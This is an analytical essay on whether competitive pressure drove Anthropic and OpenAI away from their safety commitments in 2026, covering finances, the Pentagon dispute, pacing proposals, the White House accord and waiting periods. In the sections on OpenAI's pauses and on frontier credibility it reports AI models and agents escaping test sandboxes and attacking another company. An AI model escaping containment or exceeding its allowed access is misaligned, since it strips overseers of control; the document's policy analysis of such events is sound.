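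Critics disagree about how much was lost. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises. The damage extends beyond Anthropic because it weakens the trust that the firms in *Racing to Ruin* need before they will stop.

### Whether only profit-seekers can afford the frontier

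Some critics think drift is unavoidable. They argue that only large technology companies and major investors can pay for the computing power that frontier models need. These backers will not spend tens of billions of dollars on a model that the developer might decline to release. They will fund a competitor instead, so every company that remains at the frontier has to behave like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders want. On this view, boards and safety policies survive only while they interfere little with the business, and the failed dismissal of Altman is the best example.

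Anthropic's finances show how much capital frontier competition involves. Dubach notes that the company raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021 and $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. Mowshowitz puts the total raised by October at $141 billion, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic had also committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

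In November, Anthropic offered 825 million shares to the public at $70 to $78 each. At those prices, the shares that would exist after the offering were worth $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put share purchases by companies in the AI chip supply chain at $26 billion. Some of Anthropic's backers therefore profit directly when it buys more chips.

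The argument is too strong as it applies to shareholders. Investors can accept a lower profit if the shares are cheap enough. Anthropic's offering was 825 million shares, or 6.3% of the company. If investors distrusted its mission and paid 20% less per share, Anthropic would have to sell 1,031 million shares, or 7.8% of the company, to raise the same sum. That would be expensive for the existing owners, but it would not drive Anthropic from the frontier. The founders' special share would also leave new shareholders little power to overrule them.

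Contracts for computing power constrain Anthropic more than shareholders do, because a supplier can demand payment while a disappointed shareholder can only sell. To the extent that the $895 billion is a firm obligation, Anthropic needs its revenue to grow several times over, and a long pause could threaten its survival. Anthropic chose to sign those contracts, so it is partly responsible for the pressure they create.

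### Choices that cost Anthropic money

Anthropic's dispute with the American Department of Defense is the clearest counterexample to the strongest version of the capital argument, which implies that the company would never give up substantial profit for its mission. Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Dubach, the department tried to renegotiate those terms and designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" when it refused. A company that cared only about profit would probably have given way, since the designation threatened its government business and the outcome of a lawsuit was uncertain. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction and described the government's conduct as illegal retaliation.

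A company seeking only profit might still have refused, to keep employees who would otherwise have resigned or customers who admired the stand. In general, a costly choice suggests that a company has aims besides profit, but the company may later recover the cost through its reputation.

The other examples vary in strength:

- In 2023 OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive, or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. This is moderate evidence that he wanted something other than the most powerful position in the industry, though he would have been joining a company in crisis.
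- He publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have spared Anthropic some rules. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.
- He quarrelled in public with Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies AI chips, over selling chips to China. This put an important supply relationship at risk, but the export limits he favoured would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.
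- The seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens their personal reason to put profit first, but places no duty on the company.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is much weaker evidence, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk they can think of. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

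Together these choices make it unlikely that Anthropic is a pure profit-maximiser. It may still have drifted from its mission, because a company can accept real losses to defend some principles while giving up others that would cause larger losses. The military dispute concerned particular uses of Claude, while the promise Anthropic withdrew could have required a long pause, which would put the whole business at risk.

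### Telling drift from a reasoned change

A company may change a policy because it has learned something or because it has given in to pressure, and it may publish the same policy and explanation either way. Outsiders can't see its motives, but some observable facts are more likely in one case than in the other.

The timing of a company's rule changes can help show whether it is learning or drifting. A company that learns will sometimes find that its rules were too lax and tighten them, even when that is expensive. If it mostly loosens rules just before they would bind, drift is the better explanation. Anthropic's record is mixed. It gave up its general promise to pause and narrowed its security standard, but it also added new danger thresholds, regular risk reports and outside review. The additions mostly require it to disclose more, while the commitments it removed could have stopped it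 from building or releasing a model.

It also matters whether the company foresaw the circumstances it later gave as its reason. Nobody in 2023 could be sure that tests for biological danger would prove so inconclusive, so that part of Anthropic's explanation looks like something it learned. But competition from less careful developers was predictable, and Anthropic had already written that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. OpenAI's case is similar. Its founders hoped to work without needing profit, and the cost of computing power may have surprised them in 2019. But OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was meant to protect the mission in the event of great commercial success, and the company removed it when such success had become likely.

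Finally, if a developer's stated reason is sincere, it should sometimes lead the developer to act against its own interests. If Anthropic won't pause because rivals would overtake it, then it should pause when they couldn't, and its 2026 policy promises this. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a comparably dangerous model, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has that evidence. With several developers close in capability, the condition may never be met.

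On this evidence, competition has moved both OpenAI and Anthropic towards commercial aims. The case is stronger for OpenAI, which gave up its nonprofit form and then its cap on profits. Anthropic gives some reasons for its change, but the competitive pressure it cites is what its original promise was meant to resist.

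## How rivals and governments responded to restraint in 2026

Rivals responded in three ways when an AI developer held back in 2026: they held back too, carried on as before, or took the business that the developer gave up.

### The Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026, the Department of Defense penalised Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) remarks that the White House, though committed to deregulation, was willing to regulate this one company.

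Within a day of the government's move against Anthropic in late February, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But the agreement also let the department use the models for all lawful purposes, the condition Anthropic had rejected, so OpenAI's limits depended heavily on what the law already forbade. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

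Anthropic's refusal probably had some influence on OpenAI's contract, since OpenAI might well have asked for less if the refusal had not made those two uses notorious. But the refusal did not keep frontier AI from the department for long. In the earlier example, buyers ignore a precaution and the careful firm loses sales to its rival. Here the buyer disliked the precaution, which made the loss larger and faster.

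### The September call to slow down

OpenAI slowed its AI training before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, a closed environment for testing models. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* more than three weeks later.

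He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together. Finally, the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The outside evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

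Within about a day, Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter of Amodei's call to slow down.

Altman's promise is good evidence for the race to the top, because a direct competitor publicly agreed to match a specific practice and named its source. It is weaker evidence that Amodei persuaded OpenAI of the need to slow down. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and OpenAI had also had its own accident. He also matched the part of the plan that slows a company least, since a company can admit evaluators and keep training at full speed, though the evaluators may find a reason to stop.

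Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Yet on 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed three company goals, the first of which was to get through the next period of progress by building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI meant to use it on alignment and keep people involved, but such a system would also be one of the most powerful ways to speed up AI development. OpenAI also called for shared national and international standards in the document.

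OpenAI then paused training again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure sandbox the previous weekend, despite the improvements the company had made after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is the year's clearest case of a rival slowing down after Amodei's call, but the escape is a better explanation for the pause than the call.

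The law also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. If competitors agree to delay their products, a court may treat them as a cartel, however good their reasons. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law. Constantin points out that the European Commission could not easily grant one, because the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, the only comparable protection it has created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

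### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Altman's reply, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Nvidia attended the meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, which include controls within each company, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that the accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

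Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. If so, the idea spread quickly. Meta, which had been slow to publish a safety framework, signed the accord less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. xAI also signed, despite its failing safety grade. Imitation had barely affected these careless companies, but they joined when a president invited them.

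The framework did not require companies to give up much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An external audit can still matter if the auditor is allowed to publish or if the board fears what the audit will find. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. That would matter more, but only for the quality of companies' controls. In Gan's model, promises of this kind do not reduce the incentive to race.

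It is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced the accord. OpenAI's agents had escaped again about ten days before the signing, and Altman had called for shared standards at the UN Security Council that month. A government worried by the escapes would have had reason to summon the same companies even if Amodei had written nothing.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining* its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision.

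Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research, which gives safety researchers a head start. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement.

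*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, for example, it risked half its lead. Roger Dearnaley commented on the post that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

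A company can lose much of its lead through a delay that gives the world very little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

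| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |
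| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first estimate is a median, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. While the run is on hold, researchers can keep finding better algorithms to use in January.

The waiting period has a limited effect for a similar reason. Research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 4.7 days. If the new model would triple their speed, the wait delays them by 9.3 days. The waiting period therefore slows research more when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when slowing down matters most.

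These estimates share a model, so their rough agreement does not make them much more reliable. But even a simple upper bound is discouraging. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. If Anthropic stopped all capabilities research during each 14-day wait, the delay would total 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's estimate, even a 60-day wait would add about four months.

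All this assumes that no rival builds a dangerous model first. If a rival is three weeks behind Anthropic and does not slow down, Anthropic's own pause can delay the industry's first dangerous model by at most three weeks, however long the pause lasts. To delay it further, Anthropic has to change what its rivals do.

By 5 December no rival was known to have matched either measure. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. These releases show that the industry was still moving fast, but not how anybody responded to the delay, because the companies had trained those models before Amodei announced it. Five days is also too short for a company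 to plan and announce its own delay.

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

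OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and companies could compare models on the same texts. But a model can also become more capable through better tools or more time to reason, without predicting text any better, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build something much more dangerous.

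Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the perplexity measure a week earlier, so the essay was probably not a reply to Anthropic's delay. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman had described to staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be difficult.

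OpenAI argued that companies must share the same rules because otherwise cautious ones fall behind. Anthropic makes much the same argument, so in late 2026 the two leading rivals agreed on why neither would slow down much on its own.

Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay, to $98.85. Critics who say investors will never tolerate restraint would have expected a fall. The shares may have risen because investors thought the delay would cost the company little, or because they expected it to gain from being trusted. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause.

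### Lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

Employees had asked for government help before any chief executive did. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, staff of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter gathered 1,386 signatures, and Amodei's two essays borrowed its phrase. The letter gives some support to his claim that the market for talent pushes companies towards safety, because the employees these companies most need to keep had made a public demand. But the signatories came from different companies, so their pressure did not depend on one company setting an example.

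Anthropic's own lobbying was less well received. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that were stricter on the disputed points.

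| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| When the government can block a model | When it shows a court that a catastrophe is imminent | When the risk to the public is unacceptable, after a defined administrative process |
| State laws | The federal law overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

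Amodei also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of the essay, strongly agreed with him about liability and state laws. The new position may be what Amodei wanted all along, and the essay's principles are not binding, so the revised bill will be a better test. Still, critics with no frontier models seem to have changed Anthropic's position considerably in six weeks.

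The principles also include a compulsory version of the waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland supported the rules on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, but wanted a longer wait and limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He also thought making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

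David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is plausible for the plan's licensed testing and resident evaluators, which cost a trillion-dollar company little relative to its revenue but could be a heavy burden for a new competitor. It is much less plausible for the waiting period, which applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones. That rule restrains the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up, so a company that only wanted to protect its position would be unwise to propose it.

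Governments outside the United States were more willing to sign an agreement, though not a much stricter one. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, noted that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, which suggests that they cared more about who was asking than about what Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to do.

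### Whether a company behind the frontier would have had the same hearing

A call to slow down is more believable from a company that would risk its lead by doing so. In March 2023 Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Musk was then starting xAI, which had no model, and many people suspected he wanted time to catch up. No leading developer paused. In 2026 Altman answered Amodei within a day.

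That contrast somewhat supports the case for being at the frontier, but much else had changed in three years. Models had broken out of their test environments and attacked another company, and hundreds of employees at the leading companies had asked for a way to slow down. A similar letter in September 2026 from a respected company a few months behind the frontier might also have received an answer.

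Companies did not seem to need the best models to get access to the White House. Meta and xAI signed the accord without having them, and Nvidia, mainly a chip maker, was at the meeting. The government appears to have invited large companies whose conduct it cared about. Anthropic probably had to be one of them to be heard there, which takes strong models and a lot of money, but being first rather than third would have made little difference.

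A company that builds very capable models can report dangers it has seen first-hand, such as OpenAI's escapes. But outside evaluators can now collect some of this evidence at the leading companies and publish it without training their own models.
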